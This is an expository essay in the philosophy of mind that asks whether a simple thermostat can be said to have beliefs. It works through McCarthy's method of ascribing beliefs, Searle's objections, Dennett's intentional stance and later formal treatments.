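# Does a Thermostat Have Beliefs? A Test Case for Ascribing Beliefs to Simple Machines

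## What a thermostat does, and what it would be for it to believe something

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by switching the heating on and off. Philosophers of mind and AI theorists have used it as a test case for ascribing beliefs to machines. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, wrote that machines as simple as this "can be said to have beliefs". The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied that any theory with this consequence is false. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, placed thermostats and people on a single scale, with the thermostat very near the bottom. The three agree on how the device works but disagree about what believing is. McCarthy chose a very simple machine because it makes it easier to see what ascribing beliefs involves.

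### How the device works

A room thermostat is a feedback controller, a device that measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. The simplest kind can only turn the heating on or off. IEEE's reference page *Thermostats* calls this a two-position controller. Two settings determine its behaviour. The set point is the temperature it tries to maintain, here 20°C. The dead band is the range around the set point in which it leaves the heating as it is, here 19°C to 21°C.

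In a mechanical thermostat, the measuring part is often a bimetallic strip, which is two thin layers of different metals bonded together. The metals expand at different rates as they warm. *Bimetallic strip*, a UCSB Physics guide to a classroom demonstration, lists the expansion per degree as 18 to 19 millionths of its length for brass and roughly 11 to 12.5 millionths for steel. In a strip ten centimetres long, one degree of warming would leave the brass less than a thousandth of a millimetre longer than the steel. But the layers cannot slide past each other, so the strip bends, and its free end moves much further than either layer has grown. Manufacturers usually coil the strip into a spiral, with one end connected to the dial and the other near an electrical contact in the furnace's circuit. Turning the dial changes the temperature at which the free end meets the contact. The gap between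 the strip and the contact serves as the comparison between the room's temperature and the setting, so the thermostat needs no separate part for comparing them.

Suppose that on a winter evening the heating is off and the room is at 21°C. As the room cools, the strip slowly changes shape. The furnace stays off at 20°C, but at 19°C the circuit closes and the furnace starts. It keeps running as the room warms past 20°C, until the circuit opens at 21°C and the furnace stops. According to Explain that Stuff's *Thermostats*, an hour or more may pass before the heating comes on again, depending on the house's insulation and how cold it is outside.

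The dead band protects the switch. A controller with a single switching temperature would hold the target more tightly, but it would turn the heater on and off so rapidly that the switch would wear out, as the University of Edinburgh's *Operation of the Control Loop* explains for a water heater. Some thermostats get their two switching temperatures from a bimetallic disc, which flips inside out at the upper temperature and back at the lower.

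As a result, the heating may be either on or off at 20°C, depending on which edge of the band the room last reached. The position of the switch is this thermostat's only trace of the past. The strip responds to its own temperature, which may differ from the room's. UCSB Physics describes a short wire beneath the coil, called an anticipator, that gently heats the strip while the furnace runs, so the switch opens a little early and the room does not overshoot.

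### Belief, desire and what they are about

To believe something, in the sense that matters here, is to take it to be true. This includes everyday beliefs as well as creeds and considered opinions. One of Dennett's examples is the belief that there is milk in the fridge, which a person can hold for hours without thinking about milk. To desire something is to want it to be true. Action normally requires both a belief and a desire. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge won't go to the kitchen for it unless they also want some.

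Philosophers call states of this kind propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to something that can be true or false. The content of a belief is what is believed. If one person believes that there is milk in the fridge, another hopes so and a third doubts it, they have different attitudes to the same content. Content is also separate from wording. Searle points out that one belief can be expressed in any number of languages, and Dennett warns against treating beliefs in general as if they were sentences stored in the head. So a thermostat's lack of language does not by itself settle whether it has beliefs.

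Intentionality is the property of being about something. Despite its name, it has no special connection with doing things intentionally. The belief that there is milk in the fridge is about the milk, a fear of dogs is about dogs, and a pebble is not about anything. A state can even be about something that is not there. If somebody else finishes the milk, the belief keeps its content but becomes false.

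Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so someone who believes there is milk in the fridge and finds none should change their mind. If they want milk in the fridge, they can instead change the world to match their desire by buying some. A state's conditions of satisfaction are what must be the case for a belief to be true or a desire to be fulfilled. Searle lists "direction of fit, propositional content, and conditions of satisfaction" among the things a thermostat would need in order to have real beliefs.

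For a thermostat to believe that the room is cold, it would have to be in a state with the content that the room is cold. The state would have to be true when the room is cold and false when it is not, and it would have to combine with something like a desire to produce behaviour. The curl of the metal strip is the obvious candidate for the belief, and the setting of the dial for the desire. The strip ought to match the room, and if it does not, the strip needs adjusting. When the room does not match the dial, the furnace changes the room. The parallel is close, but it depends heavily on the claim that the strip ought to match the room. The people who installed the thermostat certainly think it ought to, but nothing in the physics of brass and steel implies this.

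### The dispute from 1943 to 1984

The idea that a feedback device can have a goal is older than McCarthy's paper. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to classify the behaviour of any object, living or not, only by its outputs and how they relate to its inputs. In their scheme, behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if signals from the goal correct it along the way, and teleological behaviour is predictive if it aims ahead of the target, as a cat does when it runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

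Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. A clock serves a purpose, but its movement isn't directed toward a final condition, and a gun can be fired at random as well as at a target. Their example of an intrinsically purposeful machine is a target-seeking torpedo. It uses negative feedback, meaning that its remaining error at each moment controls what it does next. They saw the same principle, and the same kind of failure, in the human body. A machine with poorly damped feedback overshoots its goal by more at each correction. Similarly, when a patient with damage to the cerebellum tries to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

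The 1943 paper does not mention thermostats, but a thermostat together with its furnace fits the paper's scheme well enough, as active, purposeful, governed by feedback and non-predictive. The paper attributes the counterpart of desire to machines, but does not mention belief.

According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft fire and became central to the founding of cybernetics, a new field of work on complex systems. A few years later, the philosopher Richard Taylor remarked in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that the essay's suggestions had acquired a significance that was not wholly apparent when it came out.

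McCarthy added belief in a paper whose file name suggests that the first drafts date from autumn 1976. Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory issued a version as a memo in March 1979, and the paper came out that July in a volume of essays, *Philosophical Perspectives in Artificial Intelligence*. The July version is the one to read, because McCarthy (1986) called the memo garbled in a letter to Dennett and explained that a secretary had printed the wrong file, which contained a false start.

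Searle quoted the thermostat sentence the following year, in a paper whose main target was the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. The journal, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, printed it with commentaries, including one by Dennett and one by McCarthy. In an April draft, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) attributed Searle's dismissal of the thermostat to a misunderstanding. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) lists the thermostat alongside clams, chess computers and people as things whose behaviour one can predict by treating them as rational agents, a strategy Dennett calls the intentional stance. In 1984 Searle gave the Reith Lectures, an annual series of BBC radio talks. According to Cook (1986), in *Some reflections on the 1984 Reith Lectures*, the lectures set out to reconcile our belief that we are conscious, rational and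 free with the scientific assumption that reality ultimately consists of mindless particles.

### Four things the sentence may mean

Some of the disagreement arises because the sentence "The thermostat believes the room is cold" has at least four readings, and a person can consistently accept one and reject another.

Someone who says a thermostat has beliefs may mean beliefs like ours. Searle took McCarthy to mean that the piece of metal on the wall has beliefs "in exactly the same sense" as we and our children do. This is a strong claim, because human beliefs can be strong or weak, and Searle adds that they can be nervous, dogmatic or superstitious. They also come with related beliefs. A person who believes that the room is cold has some idea of what a room is, and probably expects a jumper to help.

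A minimal belief is still a belief in the literal sense, but the standard for having one is much lower, low enough for a thermostat to meet. This is closest to McCarthy's own position. McCarthy's thermostat has no opinion about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, and we need not say that it understands the concept "too cold". In the reply to Searle, McCarthy likens such cases to 0 and 1, which the number system includes even though nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty collection or a single object.

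A speaker who ascribes a belief to a thermostat in the as-if sense claims only that it behaves as though it believed the room to be cold. This claim can be tested by whether the furnace starts, but even if it does, whether the thermostat has any belief remains open. McCarthy's advice to a child, that a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot", is equally useful on this reading, though McCarthy meant more by it. Dennett considers trying to separate the things that really have beliefs from the things we find it handy to treat as if they did, and expects the task to be endless.

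Saying that a thermostat believes something may also be a metaphor. We say that an automatic door "knows when to open", and Searle treats talk of what thermostats perceive the same way. On his account, we naturally describe tools in the terms we use for ourselves because they are extensions of our purposes. Such a metaphor may be apt or clumsy, but showing that it is literally false does not refute it.

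Searle can accept the metaphor and the as-if ascription without weakening his position, and McCarthy can give up the claim that a thermostat has beliefs like ours. They still disagree about whether there is any such thing as a minimal belief, or whether McCarthy has given that name to an as-if ascription.

Deciding whether a thermostat has beliefs involves several questions. The first is which beliefs it is supposed to have, because the claim cannot be tested until someone has written them down.

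1. Which sentences does the thermostat believe, and in which of its states?
2. Does ascribing those beliefs allow anyone to predict or explain something that the plain rule, on at 19°C and off at 21°C, does not?
3. Does anything inside the device stand for the state of the room, and does good control require that something should?
4. What is the supposed belief about (the room, the strip, the furnace), and in what circumstances would it be false?
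5. Does the thermostat have this aboutness in its own right, or only because people built it and hung it on the wall?
6. Given those answers, on which of the four readings is the sentence true?

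## Writing down what the thermostat believes: McCarthy's method

For McCarthy, saying that a machine believes, knows or wants something is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, work out its past or future behaviour, or repair or improve it. Mental terms are easiest to apply to machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know. So McCarthy defends ascribing beliefs to thermostats as legitimate, while admitting that nobody needs to do so to study them. He does this partly to provoke people who regard all such talk as sloppy.

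McCarthy also considers mental qualities one at a time, so a machine may have beliefs without having a sense of humour. He declines in advance to answer anyone who says that a machine has no mental qualities unless it can also do something else.

### Why ascribe beliefs to a program we can read

Ascribing beliefs to a program seems least necessary when we have its complete listing, because we can then find out what it will do by simulating it together with its environment, without using the concept of belief. McCarthy gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs anyway. First, we cannot tell from the listing which state the program is currently in, and what we can discover about that state may be easiest to express as a belief. Second, a simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or we may not know the starting conditions, when a person could predict the outcome from the program's beliefs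 without a computer. Third, some general statements about a program's behaviour do not follow from any finite number of simulations. Fourth, the beliefs may be easier to understand than the listing. Fifth, they are likely to be close to what the designer had in mind, so a programmer can diagnose a fault as a false belief and then look for the code responsible. Sixth, the difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

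One of McCarthy's examples is a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. If it won't run a user's program, perhaps it believes that the user doesn't want to run it, has just run it, has used up a quota, or needs something unavailable. A person can often test these hypotheses while knowing very little about the system's code.

All six reasons come from limits on what people can find out and calculate, so they apply only weakly to a thermostat, whose state anyone can see by taking the cover off. For thermostats, McCarthy claims only a modest benefit, which is that we can ascribe the same beliefs to all of them even though they measure temperature in different ways.

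### The predicate and the test it has to pass

The method begins with a belief predicate, B(s,p), which means that the machine believes sentence p when it is in state s. The person ascribing the beliefs decides which sentences the machine believes in each state and chooses the language they are written in. The machine need not contain the sentences in any form, so we can write down the beliefs of a dog or a corporation, and we can write them in French.

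B covers one machine whose workings we know. A general definition would be a single formula, B(W,M,s,p), that gave the beliefs of any machine M in any world W. McCarthy thinks this is impossible and instead proposes a second-order predicate, β(W,M,B), which applies to other predicates. It is true when B is a good account of what M believes in W. A good account agrees with our ideas of what such a machine would believe, whether or not those beliefs are true.

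McCarthy compares the procedure to solving a cryptogram. The solver guesses a cipher and checks whether it could have turned a plausible message into the text. B is like the particular cipher, and β is like the general idea of encipherment. Solvers never prove that their solution is unique, but they almost never find a second one unless the cryptogram is very short.

Since more than one predicate might pass, McCarthy says that a machine believes p only if all the reasonably good predicates agree:

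M believes p in state s ⇔ for every B, if β(W,M,B), then B(s,p).

Taken literally, the formula implies that a machine believes everything if no predicate is good enough for it, because the right-hand side is then trivially true. The formula therefore needs a condition that at least one good predicate exists, and McCarthy acknowledges that a second-order definition cannot guarantee this.

Many philosophers would define belief by behaviour instead. McCarthy objects that one mental state can prevent another from showing. For example, I may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. He also imagines a strict behaviourist trying to understand a computer. The behaviourist would make no progress by defining each of its qualities by behaviour, but could test predictions from a bold guess about its memory, arithmetic unit and control.

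McCarthy offers seven criteria for a good B:

1. The beliefs in each state should include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of the others.
2. Beliefs should change in a reasonable way. New ones should follow from old ones, or at least be plausible given them, or come from messages or observations, and the whole set should not change too fast.
3. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, though we will sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent ones to machines and people alike.
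4. Some beliefs have the form "It would be good if ..." and count as goals. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals, and the more of its behaviour this explains, the better.
5. If the machine makes assertions, it should believe them, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.
6. Sometimes we will want to ascribe beliefs about the machine's own state of mind, for example that it does not know how to fly to Boston.
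7. Fewer beliefs are better, and so are beliefs that change less, provided they account for the same behaviour and internal changes. A predicate that fits a whole family of machines is better than one that fits a single machine.

McCarthy gives an exact version of the rule of economy. A belief predicate B1 is better than another, B2, if B2 ascribes every belief that B1 does and others as well, but B1 accounts for all the outputs and changes of state that B2 does. For a stone that neither changes nor behaves, the empty predicate, which ascribes no beliefs in any state, leaves nothing unexplained. Every other predicate ascribes more and explains no more, so the stone believes nothing. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, a draft of an article for *Psychology Today*, McCarthy (1983) compares the thermostat to the number one and the stone to zero. A real stone does get warmer in the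 sun, so the argument works only if we agree not to count its temperature as a change that beliefs should explain.

### Three sentences and a goal

McCarthy's thermostat switches at one degree above and one degree below its setting. The simplest belief predicate for it uses three sentences, one for each temperature range. From the coldest range to the warmest, these are "The room is too cold", "The room is OK" and "The room is too hot". Its goal is "The room should be OK". When it believes that the room is too cold or too hot, it sends the furnace a message saying so. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything. McCarthy does not assume that the thermostat's state has parts matching those of the sentence "The room is too cold", so the thermostat need not have the concept "too cold".

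McCarthy finds that these beliefs come from observation, lead to action that suits the goal, and are consistent because they are independent of one another. But "too cold" and "too hot" exclude each other, so they are not independent, and the thermostat is consistent only because B never gives it both sentences at once. The thermostat also seems to fail the first criterion, because anyone who believes that a room is too cold should obviously believe that it is not too hot, and the thermostat has no such belief. McCarthy could answer that the thermostat's language has only three sentences and no word for "not", so there are no consequences to draw. But then the thermostat meets the criterion only because we chose its language to fit the criterion.

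By McCarthy's own rule of economy, one of the three beliefs seems unnecessary. Suppose we delete "The room is OK", so that the thermostat believes nothing in the middle temperature range. It still sends one message when it believes the room is too cold, another when it believes the room is too hot, and otherwise none. Its beliefs still change when the temperature moves from one range to another. The smaller predicate explains everything that McCarthy's does, so the rule favors it. One could object that an agent needs to believe its goal is met before it has a reason to do nothing, but the only way a device with two messages can do nothing is to send neither.

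McCarthy also considers a richer predicate, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. McCarthy is not sure which predicate is better, but would use the richer one to discuss errors in the thermometer. Suppose the strip reads two degrees high in a room at 18°C, with the dial at 20°C. With the simple predicate, we can say that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is OK. With the richer one, we can say that it believes the room is at 20°C, which also gives the size of the error. The richer predicate has a problem in the dead band, however. At a correctly measured 19.5°C, the thermostat would believe that the room was half a degree colder than it should be, and it might still leave the furnace off. We could replace the desired temperature with a desired range, but believing that the temperature is within that range is the same as believing that the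 room is OK.

McCarthy then asks about a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. The strip still bends as the room cools, but the furnace no longer responds. McCarthy would like to say that the thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone fix it. He justifies this on the grounds that we may describe the object as a broken temperature control system and not just as a collection of parts. The belief therefore depends partly on how we describe the object. An identical strip and contact on a workbench, never part of any heating system, would move in the same way but would not be a broken control system.

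Ascribing beliefs to thermostats was useful when McCarthy's house became too hot upstairs. Thermostats on the two floors controlled the flow of hot water, and a furnace thermostat kept the water in a central reservoir at the right temperature. One possible explanation was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold upstairs, and another was that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which the downstairs controller had tried and failed to close. The distinction mattered because a false belief and a failed attempt need different repairs. Nothing in the system registered the failure, so McCarthy saw no reason to say that it knew it couldn't turn off the water. The household coped by switching everything off until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The heating system could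 physically have done the same, but McCarthy says it lacked the knowledge or the will.

Complexity alone does not give a machine beliefs. McCarthy notes that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, even though they are more complex than thermostats. He thinks the same may be true of a computer's basic hardware without its program. The fourth criterion may explain why. A car of 1979 went wherever its driver steered it, so ascribing a destination to the car would explain nothing about its route. A thermostat, by contrast, keeps bringing the room back to the same temperature by switching the furnace on and off.

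### The same belief with the heating on and off

If the ascription is good, the thermostat's beliefs and goal should explain what it does with the heating. The table applies McCarthy's three sentences to a thermostat set to 20°C, which turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C.

| Room temperature | What the thermostat believes | Is its goal met, according to that belief? | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|
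| 18°C | The room is too cold | No | On |
| 20.5°C, warming | The room is OK | Yes | On |
| 20.5°C, cooling | The room is OK | Yes | Off |
| 22°C | The room is too hot | No | Off |

At 20.5°C the thermostat has the same belief and the same goal whether the room is warming or cooling, but the heating is on when the room is warming and off when it is cooling. So no rule based only on the beliefs and the goal can predict whether the heating is on. A rule would also have to include the position of the switch, which is the thermostat's only record of the past.

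This is a drawback, because someone who knows only that the thermostat believes the room is OK cannot tell whether the furnace is running, which a glance at the switch would show. The case of the warming room also fits badly with the idea that a machine does what it believes will achieve its goals, because the furnace keeps heating a room that the thermostat already believes is OK.

McCarthy describes the thermostat as sending messages, which would solve this problem for a system in which one pulse starts the furnace and another stops it. At 20.5°C, such a thermostat sends no message whether the furnace is on or off, and the furnace continues as it was. But in an ordinary mechanical thermostat, the contact stays closed for as long as the furnace runs. Its output at 20.5°C therefore depends on whether the furnace is on, and its beliefs do not explain the difference.

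Another solution is to add a belief about whether the boiler is on. Dennett includes this belief in his longer list, but McCarthy says the thermostat has no opinion on the matter. Economy does not rule the belief out, because the belief predicate no longer explains as much without it. Alternatively, the thermostat could have a changing goal, to reach 21°C while the heating is on and to let the room cool to 19°C while it is off. Either change would make the thermostat's mental states fit its behaviour again, but the added belief or goal would only duplicate the position of the switch.

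### Are the criteria too loose?

McCarthy concedes that the criteria are vague. This would matter if widely different sets of beliefs met them for the same machine, or if some sets that met them were far from our intuitions. He thinks radically different but equally good ascriptions are unlikely for systems of practical interest. If they were common, we would often be unable to settle what our acquaintances believe.

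The computer scientist Yoav Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, describes a light switch as a very cooperative agent, which transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. We flick the switch to tell it what we want. Shoham considers this description perfectly coherent but pointless, since we have a simpler mechanical one. Yet the switch does well on McCarthy's criteria. Its beliefs are consistent, come from messages, and lead to action that suits its goal. The rule of economy doesn't exclude them either, because a predicate that ascribed no beliefs would leave the switch's behaviour unexplained. The rule compares belief predicates only with one another, never with a description that doesn't use beliefs, so it excludes beliefs for the stone but not for the light switch.

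Shoham therefore asks for more. To justify calling part of a machine a belief, we need a precise theory of belief that matches common sense, a demonstration that the part obeys the theory, and a demonstration that the theory plays a nontrivial role in analysing or designing the machine. A thermostat fails the last requirement if, as McCarthy says, we can understand it perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to it. Shoham's example of success is research on how computers in a network coordinate, where a processor knows something if it is true in every possible state of the network in which the processor's own state is the same. Researchers could do without the word "knows", but their statements would become complex and they would lose the intuition behind them.

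We can apply this definition of knowledge to the switch of a working thermostat. While the switch is closed, the room may be at any temperature below 21°C, and while it is open, at any temperature above 19°C. So the switch can know that the room is below 21°C or that it is above 19°C, but it never knows that the room is OK. The curl of the strip gives finer information about the temperature, but only the switch's position controls the furnace.

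The thermostat example is a better reply to a different complaint. Shoham cites a warning by McDermott, another AI researcher, against arbitrarily giving the parts of a program impressive names. If the labels were arbitrary, we could swap them and lose nothing. Suppose that the dial is at 20°C and the strip reads 18°C, and call the dial's setting the belief and the strip's reading the goal. The thermostat now believes that the room is at 20°C and wants it to be at 18°C, so it should leave the heating off. In fact it turns the heating on. The swapped labels therefore fail McCarthy's fourth criterion, so the criteria do restrict which labels we can use.

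More recent mathematics casts doubt on McCarthy's hope that rival ascriptions would be rare. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) describe a system by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. They represent what the system believes and what it is trying to achieve by an imagined environment containing a signal for success, which the system may be unable to observe. The ascription is permissible if the system's way of responding gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. They show that every system has at least one permissible ascription, possibly a trivial one, and that there are generally many. For example, an environment in which success comes no matter what the system does is a permissible ascription for any system, even a stone, because every way of responding is equally good.

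These results don't refute McCarthy, because they concern only something like the fourth criterion, and the stone would still have no beliefs by the criterion of economy. But if behaving sensibly in the light of some beliefs and goals is so easy, the vaguer criteria have to exclude a great deal. McCarthy's comparison with cryptograms raises the same difficulty. He made an exception for very short cryptograms, which might have several solutions, and a thermostat has only three or four states, so several sets of beliefs might fit it too.

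Like B, *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) assigns beliefs to a machine's physical states, but here each belief is a set of probabilities about something hidden from the machine. The paper also replaces the vague demand that beliefs change reasonably with an equation that they must satisfy when new data come in. An assignment is consistent only if it meets this condition. Even then, which consistent interpretation we adopt is partly up to us.

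Pure interpretationism is the view that if we can interpret something as having certain beliefs, it has them. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), some versions of this view might imply that even thermometers have beliefs and desires. The alternative is to require further background conditions for belief, but none of McCarthy's seven criteria clearly separates the thermostat from the light switch.

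### Does the thermostat meet McCarthy's own standard?

By McCarthy's definition, an ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it does about a person. If I learn that a guest believes my living room is too cold, I can expect the guest to ask for the heating, close a window, borrow a jumper or put up with it, depending on what else the guest believes and wants. If I learn that my thermostat believes the room is too cold, I can expect the furnace to start. Both statements describe a state that normally arises in cold rooms and tends to get them heated. The ascription to the guest gives much more information than that, so the ascription to the thermostat is legitimate only if the shared part is enough. In that case, it is hard to see why ascribing beliefs to Shoham's light switch would not be legitimate too.

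*The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) describes a looser standard, using a dog as the example. McCarthy writes that "The dog wants to go out" is useful partly because it "corresponds in an informative way with similar statements about people". The speaker need not claim that the dog can form the thought "I want to go out". A thermostat can meet this standard, but the comparison with the dog shows how slight its beliefs are. McCarthy points out that a dog can show in many ways that it wants to go out, so the statement about the dog is not shorthand for any particular thing it has done or will do. The statement about the thermostat is close to shorthand for the fact that a metal strip has bent past a certain point.

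In the December note *Ascriptionism*, McCarthy (1983) proposes that things have mental properties only in the sense that we can usefully ascribe such properties to them. This ties the legitimacy of ascribing beliefs much more closely to its usefulness. If McCarthy is right, conceding that it is of little use to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat also means conceding that the thermostat has them only in a very slight sense. McCarthy also recommends studying belief through common cases on which nearly everyone agrees, and calls much of the philosophical work on the limits of belief useless pedantry. By that standard, a thermostat is an awkward example. McCarthy could still defend it as a simple illustration of the method, but not as a good case for discovering what belief is.

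### How a thermostat must grow

McCarthy planned to make the thermostat in his 1983 article more and more elaborate until, as his *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983) put it, "it is hard to describe what is known about it without using mental qualities". The article begins with a simpler example, the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that on a radiator the control would "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold, while on a draughty window sill it would do the opposite. McCarthy thought the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks. The word "think" probably helped some customers, although most people could understand the warning without it.

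The blanket is too simple for us to gain much by saying that it wants something. McCarthy writes in the notes that saying a program wants something is most useful when the program has several ways of getting it, perhaps including some we don't know about. His example is a computer that wants more paper in its printer. This is different from the printer being out of paper, because the computer might ask early if it expects a long job or if the competent operator is about to go off duty. It might also be wrong about how much paper is left. A simple thermostat has only one way of warming a room, so saying how much it wants the room warm explains nothing more about what it does.

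The article's most elaborate example is a home climate controller that McCarthy imagined Honeywell might sell in ten or twenty years. It knows what temperature and humidity each member of the family prefers, and it can detect who is in the room. When several people are there, it finds a compromise that takes account of who has most recently had to put up with the wrong climate. Honeywell's psychologists may even have added a formula for social rank, based on how loudly people speak. Someone who finds the room uncomfortable might consider four explanations:

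- The controller is trying to do the right thing but can't, because a valve is stuck. In that case it should have complained.
- It regards Grandpa as more important and is keeping the room hot in case he comes in.
- It has confused the person in the room with Grandpa.
- It has forgotten what climate this person likes.

The room may be equally hot in all four cases, but the remedies differ. A plumber can free a stuck valve. If the controller is expecting Grandpa, somebody should tell it that he isn't here. McCarthy thinks a child who could not read the technical appendix would understand this explanation and could ask an adult to tell the controller something.

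Several of McCarthy's criteria that hardly apply to a simple thermostat matter for this controller. It can lose memories and mistake one person for another. It can draw conclusions from who is present, and a well-designed one would report its own failures. It also has several beliefs at once, so different combinations of them can lead to the same hot room.

An engineer with the appendix and access to the controller's memory might still describe all this without mental terms, by giving the weight assigned to Grandpa and the identity stored for the person in the room. McCarthy would not see this as an objection, because his reasons for ascribing beliefs were always about what people can find out. The family cannot inspect the memory, and according to McCarthy, the designer would have used mental terms to write the specifications. With a simple thermostat, even the family can do without mental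 terms, since anyone can say that it turns the heat on at 19°C and off at 21°C.

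## Checking whether belief talk predicts anything a plain description does not

Anyone who knows the plain rule can predict what the furnace will do, so it is hard to see what ascribing beliefs to the thermostat adds. McCarthy can accept this, since he never claimed that we need to ascribe them. It is more awkward for Dennett, who thinks that a thing has beliefs if ascribing them predicts its behavior well enough, and that there is nothing more to having them.

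### One thermostat, three predictions

Dennett began to develop this view in *Intentional Systems* (1971). The view rests on a distinction between three strategies for predicting things, which he calls stances. Suppose the room is at 20°C, the furnace is off, and a window is open.

We predict from the physical stance by finding out what the thermostat is made of and applying the laws of physics. To calculate the temperature at which the circuit will close, we need to know how thick the brass and steel are, how much each expands, how tightly the maker coiled the strip and how far its free end is from the contact. The calculation is laborious, but the same method works in cases nobody planned for. If paint has glued the strip in place, we can still predict that the furnace will stay off.

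From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thermostat will do what its makers designed it to do. The dial is at 20°C and this model switches one degree either side, so the furnace will start at 19°C. Dennett's example is an alarm clock. Almost anyone can look at one and tell when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we can no longer predict what it will do from its design and have to return to the physics. McCarthy points out in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that lesser faults don't force us back that far. We can notice that a clock runs slow and still predict when it will ring. In the same way, a householder who knows that a thermostat reads two degrees high can set the dial two degrees higher.

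From the intentional stance, we treat the thermostat as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. One of Dennett's rules is to ascribe belief in every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and available through its experience. The thermostat hangs in the room, so we expect it to believe that the room is too cold when it is. We also ascribe to it a desire for the room to be OK, so we predict that it will then turn on the furnace.

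The three predictions agree, but the last doesn't include a temperature until we decide what the thermostat counts as too cold. We get that figure, 19°C or below, from the design. Without it, we can predict only that the furnace will start at some point as the room cools, and adding it gives us the plain rule again. McCarthy even suggests in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* that the intentional stance may be an example of the design stance, because a system couldn't achieve its goals with the information and computing ability it has unless it were organised in that way.

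### How much prediction makes a believer

According to Dennett, a true believer is any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. Whether this stance works on a given thing is a matter of fact. Dennett compares it with astrology. If birth dates let us predict some people's lives, we could call those people astrological systems, and we would want to know why the method worked on them. As far as anyone knows, there are no such people, but there are many intentional systems.

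The beliefs we ascribe to a thermostat reliably predict its behavior, except in the dead band, but there is little behavior to predict. In a typical chess position, the intentional stance narrows a player's many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. A thermostat's contact is either open or closed, so a prediction can only choose between two possibilities. Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate an intentional system as could hold our attention for more than a moment. He gives no minimum for "voluminously", so his definition alone doesn't settle whether the thermostat barely qualifies or barely fails.

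In a lecture, Dennett raised the objection that everything would qualify as having beliefs, and used the lectern as his example. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett disqualifies it because ascribing the belief and desire gives us no predictive power that we did not already have. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its belief and desire to fit.

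As with the lectern, ascribing beliefs to the thermostat predicts nothing new for someone who already knows the plain rule, because we chose its three beliefs to fit its three temperature ranges. But someone who knows only what thermostats are for could work out from its beliefs and goal that opening a window will eventually start the furnace, and that putting a warm lamp under the thermostat may keep the furnace off. Nobody could learn anything comparable from the lectern's opinion of its location. So whether the thermostat passes this test depends on how much the person predicting it already knows.

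The thermostat is also a better candidate for belief than some more complicated machines. The philosopher Ned Block described a drinks machine that, in one of its states, will supply a Coke for one more nickel, and called that state a low-level analogue of wanting a nickel. Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, rejects the comparison because the machine does nothing that it could be said to think will bring it a nickel. The thermostat, by contrast, warms the room by closing a switch.

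### Engineers and Martians

Dennett accepts that engineers can fully understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. He calls ascribing them a "handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people with little mechanical aptitude. Even clever engineers may be unable to keep a clear idea of a time-sharing computer or a space probe without thinking of it as trying, wanting and believing. But that might only show that engineers have limits too. Dennett thinks it would be intolerable if something were a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer one's.

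The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated the difficulty with a story about Martians so intelligent that we are to them as simple thermostats are to engineers. They can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict, days in advance, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to suppose that anyone believes or wants anything. If the engineers' understanding of the thermostat shows that it has no beliefs, the Martians' understanding of us would seem to show that we have none either.

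Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and they correctly predict how the broker's fingers will move and how his vocal cords will vibrate. The market would have responded in the same way if he had used any of many different movements to place the order, or if another broker had placed it. Unless the Martians see that all these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares, they have missed a pattern in human behaviour that, according to Dennett, we can describe only from the intentional stance.

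Dennett also imagines a predicting contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She says hello to her husband, repeats that he will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. The human's success without these calculations would look like magic to the Martian.

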